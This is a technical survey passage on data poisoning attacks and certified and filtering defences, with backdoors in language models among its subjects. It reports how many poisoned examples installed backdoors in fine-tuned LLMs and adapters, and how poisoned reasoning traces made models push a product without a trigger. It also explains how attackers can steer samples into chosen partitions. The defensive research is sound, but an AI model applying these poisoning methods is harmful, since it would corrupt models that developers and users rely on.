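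The backdoor never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where 750 would have been 49% of the data, and it became common from about 1,000. The runs showed no steady trend with poisoning rate. This supports the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters, although the clean data in these runs varied only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples. The threshold was also many times higher than the 50 to 90 examples that gave GPT-3.5-turbo its German backdoor.

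Near the threshold, the result depended on chance. Four runs with the same data ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A single run is therefore weak evidence of how many poisoned samples an attacker needs.

The share of poisoned data still affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors activated on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 activated that rarely. This hardly matters to someone poisoning web data, who will never supply half of it, but it does restrict the attacker Pallakonda and colleagues describe, who publishes a ready-made model and chooses all the fine-tuning data.

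### Studies that report a rate

Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026), in *Thought-Transfer*, poisoned 1% of the data used to teach models to reason step by step. They changed only the written reasoning between each question and its correct answer. Reasoning about organic chemistry, for example, might contain an aside recommending a particular privacy product. Models trained on it then recommended the product when users asked about online privacy, a subject absent from the training data. The attack needed no trigger and succeeded on over 70% of target questions.

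Most of Chaudhari and colleagues' experiments used a dataset of 1,000 examples, of which 1% is ten. For an attack on code, they used 20,000, of which 1% is 200. The two attacks had different goals, so comparing them does not show whether ten poisoned examples would also have been enough in the larger dataset.

The same ambiguity affects studies that vary the poisoning rate. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) reports that a backdoor in a model that writes hardware designs worked 45.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1% and 97% of the time at 10%. If the dataset stayed the same size, the number of poisoned samples also rose tenfold, so either the rate or the number could explain the increase.

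*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports both the rate and the number of poisoned examples needed for a backdoor in an adapter, a small add-on that changes a model's behaviour. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the backdoor became reliable at 23 poisoned examples, or 4.2% of the training set, which implies a set of about 550. A defender who applied the 4.2% threshold to a dataset of 100,000 would expect the attacker to need 4,200 examples. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 15 or fewer poisoned examples were enough, which is again consistent with larger models needing fewer.

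The rate does matter for damage to a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether part of the pretraining data was corrupted. They measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text, and found that the relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

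where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If the damage depended smoothly on the rate, a would normally be 2, as they proved, but the measured values were not whole numbers. They also changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

If a were 1.5 and both constants stayed the same, spreading a fixed amount of poison through ten times as much data would reduce the damage about 32-fold. An availability attack therefore gets harder as the training set grows, as with the classifiers discussed earlier.

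## Defences that guarantee safety up to a stated number

Attack experiments show how many poisoned samples the known methods need, but a better attack might need fewer. A certificate is a proof that one prediction cannot change under any attack that uses up to a stated number of poisoned samples, including attacks not yet invented. The certified defences that work best with neural networks train many models on different parts of the data and take a vote over their predictions.

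### Deep Partition Aggregation

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training set into k parts. A hash function turns each sample into a whole number, and the remainder after dividing that number by k decides which part the sample joins. For images, the hash is the sum of the pixel values. They train a separate network, called a base model, on each part. Each base model votes on the class of a new input, and the class with the most votes wins. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

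The hash must depend on nothing but the sample itself. If a defender dealt the samples out in turn, like cards, one extra sample near the front would move every later sample to a different part and could change all the models. With a hash, inserting or removing a sample changes one part and leaves the other k − 1 as they were. Training must also be exactly repeatable, or the unchanged parts could produce different models, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples in each part and fix the random seeds. (A defender can also divide the data by date, which leads to the different guarantee in "Defences that limit an attack by time".)

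One insertion or removal can therefore change at most one vote. The most damaging change moves a vote from the leading class to a rival, which narrows the gap between them by two. If the leading class has n₁ votes and a rival has n₂, the prediction is safe from that rival for up to

ρ = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

insertions and removals. The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 0 if the leading class would win a tie and 1 if the rival would. The certificate is the smallest ρ over all the rivals.

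Suppose that 250 base models classify a photograph, with 150 votes for "stop sign", 60 for "speed limit" and 40 for "yield", and that ties go to "stop sign". At worst, 45 poisoned samples tie the top two classes at 105 votes each, and "stop sign" still wins. A 46th can make "speed limit" win by 106 votes to 104. If ties went to "speed limit" instead, the guarantee would cover only 44 poisoned samples. An altered training picture still counts as two changes, so a certificate of 45 covers only 22 altered pictures.

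The proof assumes that a single poisoned sample lets the attacker control a base model's vote completely. This is usually too pessimistic, but Shafahi and colleagues did change a prediction with one poisoned picture among 1,800 when they retrained only a network's last layer. The attacker must also reach 46 different parts. A thousand identical copies of one picture all land in the same part, so they can change only one vote. But an attacker who knows the hash can choose which part a copy lands in by making one pixel slightly brighter.

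Each certificate applies to one input. A certificate for a photograph of a stop sign does not cover a photograph of the same sign with a yellow note on it, because the base models vote again on the second photograph and the gap in votes may be smaller. To rule out a backdoor, the defender would need certificates for inputs that contain the trigger, but the defender doesn't know what the trigger is.

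Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column gives the largest number of insertions and removals at which at least half of the test pictures were both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Training pictures | Parts (k) | Pictures per part | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test set |
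|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

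The guarantee covers changes amounting to 0.85% of the training set on digits and 0.018% on CIFAR-10. The defender also gives up a lot of accuracy on CIFAR-10, where an ordinary network trained on all 50,000 pictures usually classifies more than 90% of test pictures correctly.

The attacker may need different poisoned samples for each test picture, so these figures do not mean that one attack could break all the uncertified predictions at once. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of two test pictures and an attacker who can change either prediction but not both. Neither picture has a certificate, yet accuracy cannot fall below 50%. Where Wang and colleagues could measure the difference between certified accuracy and the lowest accuracy an attack could cause, it was small. With 50 parts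 on CIFAR-10 and a single change, 67.9% of test pictures were correct and certified, while overall accuracy could not fall below 68.8%.

### The k/2 ceiling

With k parts, the largest possible gap is k votes to none, so no certificate can exceed k/2. With 250 parts the limit is 125 changes, whether the dataset has 50,000 samples or 50 million. More data can make the base models more accurate and bring the vote closer to unanimous, but once the vote is unanimous, the defender can increase the certificate only by raising k.

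Raising k leaves each base model with less data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 parts to 1,000 raises the maximum number of changes that can be certified from 25 to 500, but each model then learns from only 50 pictures. The vote is right less than half the time, so fewer than half of the test pictures can be both correctly classified and certified, whatever the number of changes. The method still works on MNIST with 3,000 parts because a network trained on only 20 digits is right about half the time, and voting across 3,000 such networks compensates for their individual errors.

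The same arithmetic limits what a defender can do about an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data. To certify against changes amounting to a share p of N samples, k must be at least 2pN, so the average base model gets at most

N / k ≤ 1 / (2p)

samples. For p = 1% that is 50 samples, and collecting more data doesn't raise it. For p = 0.1% it is 500. Partitioning can protect against a fixed share only if the task is easy enough to learn from that few examples.

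### Counting votes more carefully

Wang and colleagues' Finite Aggregation gets larger certificates by training several base models on each sample. It splits the training set into k × d small parts and gives each part to d of k × d base models, so every model still trains on about 1/k of the data. A poisoned sample can influence d votes, but the defender can check how those d models voted.

With k = 250 and d = 16, for instance, there are 4,000 votes. Suppose that, of the 16 models trained on one part, ten vote "stop sign", four "speed limit" and two "yield". At worst, a poisoned sample in that part makes all 16 vote "speed limit". The ten switches from "stop sign" narrow the gap between "stop sign" and "speed limit" by 20, the two from "yield" narrow it by 2, and the other four votes stay the same. The gap therefore narrows by 22, whereas the original method would have counted 32. The certificate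 allows for an attacker who picks the parts where this total is largest.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting because models that vote for neither of the top two classes contribute nothing to the gap between them. In the second round, every base model votes for whichever of those two classes it scored higher. If 30 of the 40 models that voted "yield" score "stop sign" above "speed limit", the second round ends 180 to 70, and an attacker needs 56 changes to reverse it, compared with 46 for the first round.

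The attacker now has other options, and the certificate has to cover the one that needs the fewest changes. One is to push "stop sign" into third place in the first round, which takes 68 changes in this example. Another is to get "yield" into the second round instead of "speed limit" and have it win there. If the 60 "speed limit" models split evenly between "stop sign" and "yield", that takes 56 changes, so the certificate rises from 45 to 55.

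An anonymous reviewer suggested that Rezaei and colleagues could improve results further by training several networks on each part with different random seeds and averaging their scores. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test pictures that each method classified correctly and certified, with k = 250.

| Method | Networks trained | Up to 10 changes | Up to 20 changes | Up to 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
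| Partition aggregation | 250 | 44.3 | 34.0 | 13.6 |
| Finite Aggregation | 4,000 | 46.5 | 37.6 | 15.8 |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 4,000 | 48.3 | 40.7 | 20.5 |
| Averaged networks with run-off | 4,000 | 46.9 | 39.5 | 19.8 |

Most of these gains take a lot of extra training time. Rezaei and colleagues needed about three hours to train the 250 networks and 47 hours for the 4,000. The run-off alone requires no extra training, and it certified up to 3.1 percentage points more CIFAR-10 pictures than plain partitioning. It slightly lowers accuracy when nobody attacks, because it also counts votes from models that were wrong about the picture in the first round.

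The largest reported improvement calls for caution. With 50 parts and 32 averaged networks per part, the run-off certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, compared with 27.5% for 16 networks per part. On traffic signs, the same doubling improved the results by less than half a percentage point.

None of these methods raises the ceiling. When all the models agree, each poisoned sample can again do its full damage, and the certificate is k/2 at most. (Whether any other method could do much better is a question for "Why a fixed number fails when the attacker can add more".)

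### Random subsamples and nearest neighbours

Bagging is an older way of training many models, each on a random sample of the data. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, showed that it comes with a certificate of its own. Each base model trains on s samples drawn at random from all n, and the same sample may come up more than once. A poisoned sample can influence a model only if the draw includes it. If Δ is the difference between the shares of models that vote for the top two classes, the prediction withstands r altered samples as long as

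1 − (1 − r/n)^s < Δ/2

The left side is the chance that a draw includes at least one altered sample. With 60,000 training pictures, draws of 100 and a gap of 0.8, the attacker has to affect 40% of the models, and the certificate covers up to 305 altered pictures. Larger draws make the base models more accurate but are more likely to include an altered sample, the same trade-off as in choosing k.

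Nobody can train a model on every possible draw, so Jia and colleagues train 1,000 models and estimate the vote shares statistically. In their tests, the chance that any of 10,000 certificates was wrong was at most 0.1%. Wang and colleagues object that a service in use answers an unlimited number of queries, so the chance that at least one certificate is wrong keeps growing. However, bagging works with training procedures that are not exactly repeatable.

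Random selection is a closely related method in which each base model's training set includes each sample independently with a fixed probability. Wang and colleagues show that Finite Aggregation becomes random selection as d approaches infinity. They also report that partitioning certifies more than 46% of CIFAR-10 images against 10 poisoned samples, while bagging and random selection each certify less than 40%.

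That comparison is fair for inserted samples, but partition aggregation counts an altered sample twice and bagging counts it once. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues used bagging to certify 91.1% of test digits against 100 altered samples. Partition aggregation counts the same attack as 200 changes, and it certified 86.5% of test digits against that many. The two experiments used different networks, so the difference may not be entirely due to the method, but bagging is probably the better choice against an attacker who alters existing samples.

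A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no separate base models. It finds, say, the 101 training samples most similar to the input and predicts their most common label, with each sample counting as one vote. Inserting a sample can displace one of these neighbours, and removing a neighbour lets the next nearest in. Either way one vote changes, so the certificate is again half the gap, and it cannot exceed half the number of neighbours. The weakness is the measure of similarity. Comparing raw pixels works badly for most pictures, and if a network learns a better measure from the same training set, a poisoned sample can change that measure and affect every vote.

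### Guarantees against wrong labels

A defender who trusts the inputs and doubts only the labels can prove much stronger guarantees. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied randomised smoothing to labels in 2020. In effect, they flip every training label with a fixed probability, train a model, repeat this many times and take the most common prediction. Because the noise already flips many labels, a few deliberate flips hardly change how often each prediction comes up. For linear models, they calculate the result from a formula instead of training the noisy copies.

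Levine and Feizi report that smoothing certified half of the CIFAR-10 test set against 175 flipped labels. On MNIST, however, its accuracy without any attack was below 60%.

Levine and Feizi's version for label flips trains every base model on all the pictures but gives it the labels of only one part. They also choose the parts so that changing a label never moves a picture to another part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, the vote was 89% accurate, compared with 44.5% for ordinary partitioning. Half of the test set was safe from 392 flipped labels. With 50 parts, half was safe from 25 flipped labels, which is the ceiling of k/2, where k is the number of parts.

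This defence suits a company that collects its own pictures and hires people to label them. It gives no protection if the attacker supplies the pictures, because the base models all use features learned from the whole collection. Jia and colleagues similarly improved their results on CIFAR-10 with a network pretrained on ImageNet and had to assume that nobody had poisoned it.

Smoothing does badly when the attacker can also change the inputs. Jia and colleagues tested a version that adds noise to pixels as well as labels. Its certificate counts changed values, and one altered MNIST digit can account for 785 (784 pixels and a label). With 50 altered digits in a training set of 13,007, the method could not certify any accuracy.

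### Differential privacy

Differential privacy, which adds randomness to training, was designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set. In the simplest form of the definition, a training procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one sample multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. An outcome can be any property of the finished model, including whether it misclassifies a chosen email, so the definition also limits what a poisoned sample can do.

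For m changed samples the factors multiply, giving

P(outcome after m changes) ≤ e^(mε) × P(outcome on clean data)

With ε = 0.1, ten changed samples can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to 2.7, and 100 can raise it by a factor of up to about 22,000. Suppose a private spam filter trained on clean mail has a 1% chance of blocking the Harlow bid. After ten poisoned emails, the chance is at most 2.7%. After 46, the limit is 99.5%, and with 47 or more it exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing.

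The differential privacy guarantee weakens with every poisoned sample, whereas a vote certificate holds fully up to its limit and guarantees nothing beyond it. A smaller ε would extend the privacy guarantee to more samples, but it requires more noise in training and usually reduces accuracy. An equally strong guarantee against ten times as many poisoned samples needs an ε one tenth as large.

Jia and colleagues compared bagging with differential privacy on the digits 1 and 7, using ε = 0.3 and a slightly looser definition of differential privacy that tolerates rare exceptions. With 50 poisoned samples, the certified accuracy was 97% for bagging and 0% for differential privacy. The 0% is expected, because the privacy guarantee then allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of e^(50 × 0.3), which is more than three million. These figures are provable guarantees, and the private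 models may have held up better against actual attacks.

### Exact certification

Certificates from voting rest on worst-case assumptions about each base model. In February 2026, Sosnin and colleagues instead calculated what an attacker could do to a single, ordinarily trained model. They wrote the whole training run as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each training sample records whether the attacker changed it, and the budget limits how many can be "yes". Further equations describe every parameter update and the final test.

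Each attack the solver finds proves that a certain amount of damage is possible. The solver also relaxes some of the problem's constraints to compute an upper limit on the damage any attack can do. If the most damaging attack found reaches that limit, it is the best possible attack and the limit is an exact certificate. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, but it may overstate the possible damage.

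All the models had a single linear layer, and the three training sets contained 80, 100 and 320 samples. The solver could prove the exact answer within an hour for at most five flipped labels in the set of 100. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and each choice leads to a different training run. The set of 320 records the progress of diabetes. For this set, the solver found the most damaging way to shift 50 of the target values, and training on the result made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

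This is far too small for practical use, but it provides a check on faster methods. Earlier techniques that track the possible parameter values through each training step, without changing how the model is trained, certified 0% accuracy in all of these experiments. The exact results show that the 0% figure can come from imprecision in the techniques rather than a weakness in the model.

### Language models

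Voting is more complicated when a model generates text, because each token depends on those before it. An attacker who changes the third token may change everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) have the base models vote on each token, then continue from the winning one. The certificate for a whole passage is the smallest certificate of any token in it.

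A defence for generated text can guarantee stability, meaning that the attacker cannot change the text, or validity, meaning that the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is easier to certify. Suppose 250 base models give 150 votes to one word, 60 to a second, 40 to a third and none to a harmful fourth. The attacker can replace the leading word with the second by changing 46 votes, but needs to change 76 to make the harmful word win, since 75 would only tie it with the leader.

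Ghitu and Wicker's largest experiment certified an assistant's choice of software tool. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on each. For at least half of the test requests, no attacker who poisoned fewer than 249 examples could make the assistant call a different valid tool. That number is about 0.5% of the training set and just under the k/2 ceiling of 250. The certificates do not show that the original choice was right, and the assistant picked the correct tool for only 67% of requests, compared with 40% before fine-tuning.

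Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Adapting only the last three layers, so the models could share the rest of the computation, made this about six times faster, but the median certificate fell to 163 and accuracy to 54%.

Free-form text was harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between chatbot answers into 20 parts and trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on them. With one changed sample, plain voting certified that about the first six tokens of an average answer would not change. With nine changed samples, close to the maximum of ten, it certified less than one token. The validity guarantee held up better, and still ruled out about eight or nine tokens of an unsafe answer with nine changed samples.

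In tests, voting resisted much larger attacks than it could certify. When Ghitu and Wicker manipulated 10% of the preference data to make models mention a chosen person, company or topic, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time without voting and less than 6% of the time with it in every test. However, they used an attack from earlier work, and an attacker who designed the samples to sway many base models at once might do better.

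These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the base models start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could influence every vote. To certify pretraining too, a developer would have to pretrain each base model separately. The largest model that Souly and colleagues backdoored with 250 poisoned documents trained on 260 billion tokens. A certificate against 250 insertions requires splitting the data into at least 500 parts, which leaves 520 million tokens for each base model. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is the right amount for a 26-million-parameter model, one five-hundredth the size of the original.

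## Filters and robust training that assume a number

Training hundreds of base models is too expensive for most developers, who would rather clean the data and train one model. A filter scores each training sample by how suspicious it looks, and the developer removes the samples with the worst scores. Robust training drops suspicious samples or gives them less weight during training. Either way, someone has to decide how many samples to distrust. Some methods take that number as an input, while others set it indirectly through a threshold or the data that defines what is normal.

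### Distance from the class average

The simplest filters treat poisoned samples as outliers. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed two such filters for classifiers with two labels. Both use the centroid μ_y, which is the average of all inputs with label y, and the centroid μ_z of the other class. The sphere filter keeps a sample (x, y) only if

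‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ r_y

and the slab filter keeps it only if

|(x − μ_y) · (μ_y − μ_z)| ≤ s_y

The sphere filter removes samples that are too far from their centroid in any direction. The slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two centroids. The defender chooses the limits r_y and s_y. If the defender sets them to remove 30% of the data, for example, the filters remove 30% whether or not anyone has attacked.

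Steinhardt and colleagues first tested filters that used the true centroids, which no real defender would know. They trained a support vector machine on 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7 and let the attacker add up to about 3,900 poisoned images, 30% of the clean total. They calculated that no attack could raise the test error above 7%, and the most damaging attack they tried raised it to 4%. The 7% bound is approximate because it assumes that errors on training and test data are similar and that the filters remove no important clean samples. Calculating it also requires a clean dataset, so the method can help in designing a defence but cannot certify a model trained on data of unknown quality.

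Steinhardt and colleagues then computed the centroids from the poisoned data, as a real defender would have to. An attack with the same number of poisoned images raised the test error from 1% to 40%. On photographs of dogs and fish, the error rose from 1% to 22%. If all 3,900 poisoned digits carry the same label, they make up more than a third of that class and pull its centroid more than a third of the way towards their own average. The slab turns with the centroid, so it lets through samples that a slab based on the true centroids would have excluded. With 650 poisoned digits (5%), the centroid moves less than a tenth of the way, and they could still certify that the error would stay low.

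Even filters that used the true centroids did not protect a classifier trained on 25,000 IMDB reviews. Adding 750 poisoned reviews (3%) raised its error from 12% to 23%, the result that Shafahi and colleagues cite. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so an attacker has many ways to write poisoned reviews that pass the filters.

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later attacked a wider range of filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on training loss. They again added 3% poisoned data, which raised the error from 3% to 24% on a spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. The filters did stop older attacks that were not designed to evade them.

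### Trimmed regression

A regression model predicts a number, such as a house price, instead of a label. TRIM, a well-known defence for such models, trains only on the samples that fit best. If the defender has N samples and assumes that at most m are poisoned, TRIM looks for the parameters θ and the set S of N − m samples that

minimise Σ (f_θ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over all i in S

The procedure fits a model to N − m samples, calculates the error on all N, keeps the N − m samples with the smallest errors, and repeats until the selection stops changing. The total error of the selected samples never rises, so the procedure eventually stops, though not always at the best selection.

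The role of m is easiest to see in a model that always predicts the average of its training data. Suppose the clean readings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, with an average of 4.5, and the defender sets m = 2.

| Poisoned readings | Average without TRIM | Readings removed | Average with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | Two clean ones from the ends | 3.5, 4.5 or 5.5 |
| 20, 20 | 7.6 | 20, 20 | 4.5 |
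| 20, 20, 20, 20 | 9.7 | 20, 20 | 7.6 |
| 8, 8 | 5.2 | 1, 2 | 6.1 |

TRIM works perfectly when the defender has correctly guessed the number of poisoned readings and those readings stand out. If there are more than expected, some remain, and if there are none, TRIM discards clean data. In the last row the guess is correct but the poisoned readings look normal, so TRIM removes clean readings and leaves the average further from 4.5 than it would be with no defence.

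Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, found the same problem in real data. Their attacks balance damage against the risk of detection, and they varied the balance from damage alone to almost pure stealth. The attacker knew the model and the training data but not the defence. They tested TRIM and two alternatives on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and the energy use of appliances. One alternative, Huber regression, limits the influence of large errors. The other, SEVER, looks for samples with unusual gradients. For each defence they calculated

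gain = (error without defence − error with defence) / error without defence

A negative gain means that the developer would have done better with no defence. Most of the defences had a negative gain against the stealthiest attacks. Even against attacks that were not designed to be stealthy, some defences helped only at low poisoning rates, such as below 15%, and had a negative gain at higher rates. The defences did no better overall when the model was a neural network.

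Poisoned samples close to the clean data are harder to detect, but each does less damage, so the attack needs more of them. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that adding more can be easy. Industrial data often comes from many identical sensors, and an attacker who can compromise one can compromise the rest with almost no extra effort.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that most defences for regression assume the defender knows the poisoning rate, and that a wrong estimate can make the model worse on both poisoned and clean data. Their defence, BayesClean, doesn't need an estimate. It rejects samples by comparing them with the uncertainty in the model's predictions. The researchers report that it does better than earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisoned samples.

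### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Filters against backdoors usually examine features from inside a trained network instead of raw inputs. Tran, Li and Madry introduced one called spectral signatures in 2018. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, takes the features f(x) of every sample in one class, and subtracts the class average f̄. They then find the direction v in which the features vary most and give each sample the score

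score(x) = ((f(x) − f̄) · v)²

The features of samples with the same trigger tend to differ from the class average in the same direction. If there are enough of these samples, v points in that direction and they get the highest scores. The defender removes 1.5 times as many samples as they think an attacker could have added to the class, then trains a new network on the rest.

A defender who expects at most 100 poisoned samples therefore removes 150. The table shows the best possible result, in which every poisoned sample scores higher than every clean one.

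| Poisoned samples in the class | Poisoned samples left | Clean samples lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 150 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 150 | 0 | 0 |
| 500 | 350 | 0 |

With 500 poisoned samples, at least 350 remain however good the scores are. That is seven times as many as Chen and colleagues needed for their backdoor in a set of 600,000 photographs. The defender could set the filter for 500 instead, but they don't know which class the attacker chose, so they would have to remove 750 samples from every class. With ten classes and no attack, they would lose 7,500 clean samples.

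Activation clustering uses similar features but divides each class into two groups and flags the smaller one as poisoned. The defender doesn't enter a number of poisoned samples, but the method assumes they are a minority of their class. If an attacker adds 6,000 poisoned samples to a class with 5,000 clean ones, the smaller group is the clean one. If a class has no poisoned samples, the method still divides it in two, and the defender needs another test to avoid discarding the smaller group.

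### Neighbours and negative impact

Deep k-NN, a filter for clean-label attacks, removes a sample if its label is not the most common one among the k samples with the most similar features. This suits feature collision, where a picture labelled "dog" has the features of a fish, so most of its neighbours are fish.

However, the poisoned pictures are also neighbours of one another. With k = 101 and only two labels involved, neighbours labelled "dog" outvote those labelled "fish" if there are at least 51 of them. The defender therefore has to choose k according to the number of poisoned samples. A larger k withstands more of them but also removes more unusual clean samples, such as a rare breed of dog with few others like it in the data.

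One of the filters that Gulciftci and Gursoy designed against Beta Poisoning fails if there are too many or too few poisoned samples. These samples form a tight cluster in the middle of the wrong class. For each sample, the filter finds the most common label among the nearest 10% of the data and among the nearest 20%, and flags the sample if the two differ. In a dataset of 1,000, each member of a cluster of 60 has mostly poisoned samples among its nearest 100 neighbours but mostly clean ones among its nearest 200, so the filter flags it. The filter misses a cluster of 40 because the clean label is the most common at both distances, and a cluster of 120 because the poisoned label is.

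Two other filters by Gulciftci and Gursoy had perfect scores on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. One flags samples that are unusually close to their neighbours, the reverse of an outlier test, and the other uses the distance to the class averages. They designed these filters around the known characteristics of one attack, and the results do not carry over to attacks with different characteristics.

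Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called rejection on negative impact along with their spam attacks. The defender trains the model with and without a candidate sample and rejects the sample if it noticeably lowers accuracy on a set of test messages. This worked well against dictionary emails, each of which does a lot of damage, but it failed against the focused attack because the defender has no copy of the target email to test on.

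The method has no setting for the number of poisoned samples, but it tests samples one at a time. In the Harlow example, the first planted email raises the bid's spam score from 0.02 to 0.16, far below the cut-off of 0.9. If all ten are already in the mailbox, removing one lowers the score from 0.96 to 0.95, and the filter still blocks the bid. Even a defender who tested on the bid itself would never see a single email change the verdict. The method would also require retraining a neural network once for every sample in the dataset.

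### Clean-label filters compared

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested several filters on the same attacks. The table gives the results for gradient matching on CIFAR-10, averaged over 20 poisoned datasets. Each dataset had 500 poisoned pictures among 50,000, with pixel changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

| Filter | Pictures removed | Poisoned pictures among them | Attack success rate | Accuracy |
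|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |

Meta-Sift ranks samples by how clean they appear, and Han and colleagues always removed the bottom 1,000. EPIC drops samples whose gradients are unlike the others'. It removed 40% of the dataset but caught only 60 poisoned pictures, whereas removing 40% at random would have caught about 200.

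The last two columns are weaker evidence about the filters than the counts of poisoned pictures found. Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the pictures, which can hardly explain a drop of almost five points in accuracy. The undefended network was probably trained differently from the others, and this may also explain part of the fall in attack success.

SAGE, Han and colleagues' own method, needs no estimate of the number of poisoned samples. An expert checks a few pictures, and the defender keeps 22 of them: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a different dataset measures how similar every other picture is to these 22. Each picture's score is the share of poisoned pictures among the 22, weighted by their similarity to it, and the defender removes any picture that scores 0.5 or higher.

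Across three attacks at three strengths, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned pictures on average. Between 35% and 51% of the pictures it removed were clean, a loss of at most about 1% of the dataset. In one test on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned pictures, but the attack success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. Han and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker.

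Finding the two poisoned pictures may be the difficult part. Han and colleagues cite an experiment from the Meta-Sift paper in which 48 professional annotators inspected data from 16 attacks. When the attack changed the pictures but not the labels, the annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned samples, which is close to guessing. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a perfect inspector would have to look at about 200 random pictures to find two poisoned ones, and an inspector who misses 86% would have to look at about 1,400. SAGE relies on slower forensic checks, which should do better, but Han and colleagues did not measure by how much.

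Other filters need a larger set of entirely clean samples, from 100 to 10,000, and mistakes in that set can severely weaken detection. Han and colleagues report that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector perform worse than random selection.

They also tested four clean-label backdoors, each with 1% of the training pictures poisoned. The first four rows give the attack success rate, in per cent.

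| Attack | No filter | Activation clustering | SPECTRE | FLARE | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2 | 4.3 | 12.4 | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.6 | 7.0 | 27.2 |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8 | 93.8 | 56.1 | 10.2 | 46.2 |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 | 7.2 | 34.0 |
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 95–95 | 90–95 | 90–94 | 46–55 | 93–95 |

SPECTRE refines spectral signatures, and FLARE searches for clusters in all of a network's layers. Activation clustering almost eliminated the Narcissus backdoor but had no effect on the other backdoors, although each attack poisoned the same number of pictures. Assuming the right number is therefore not enough if the poisoned samples don't form the kind of group that the filter is designed to detect. Attacks had the lowest success rates overall against FLARE, but it discarded so much data that the resulting models were of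 little use.

### Malware labels

Deep k-NN and similar filters rely on the labels, which can be wrong even if everyone involved in labelling is honest. Developers of malware detectors often label their training files with the verdicts of antivirus programs. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed those verdicts by making small changes to files, with little effect on the features a machine-learning detector uses. A detector trained on the altered files tends to misclassify the unaltered originals.

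Yang and colleagues labelled files with 13 antivirus engines, trained eight detectors and targeted 60 files, half of them malware and half harmless. The attack succeeded 56% of the time on average with five poisoned files per target, and 92% of the time with 100. One target's 100 poisoned files were 0.06% of the training set, but the poisoned files for all 60 targets made up 3.7%. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

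The strongest of the six defences tested still left the attack with an average success rate of 82%. One of the six was partition voting with k = 5. A vote among five base models can be certified against at most two changes to the training set, so its failure against 100 poisoned files per target does not contradict the theory. The result does show that a certified method may offer little protection when a developer chooses k for convenience.

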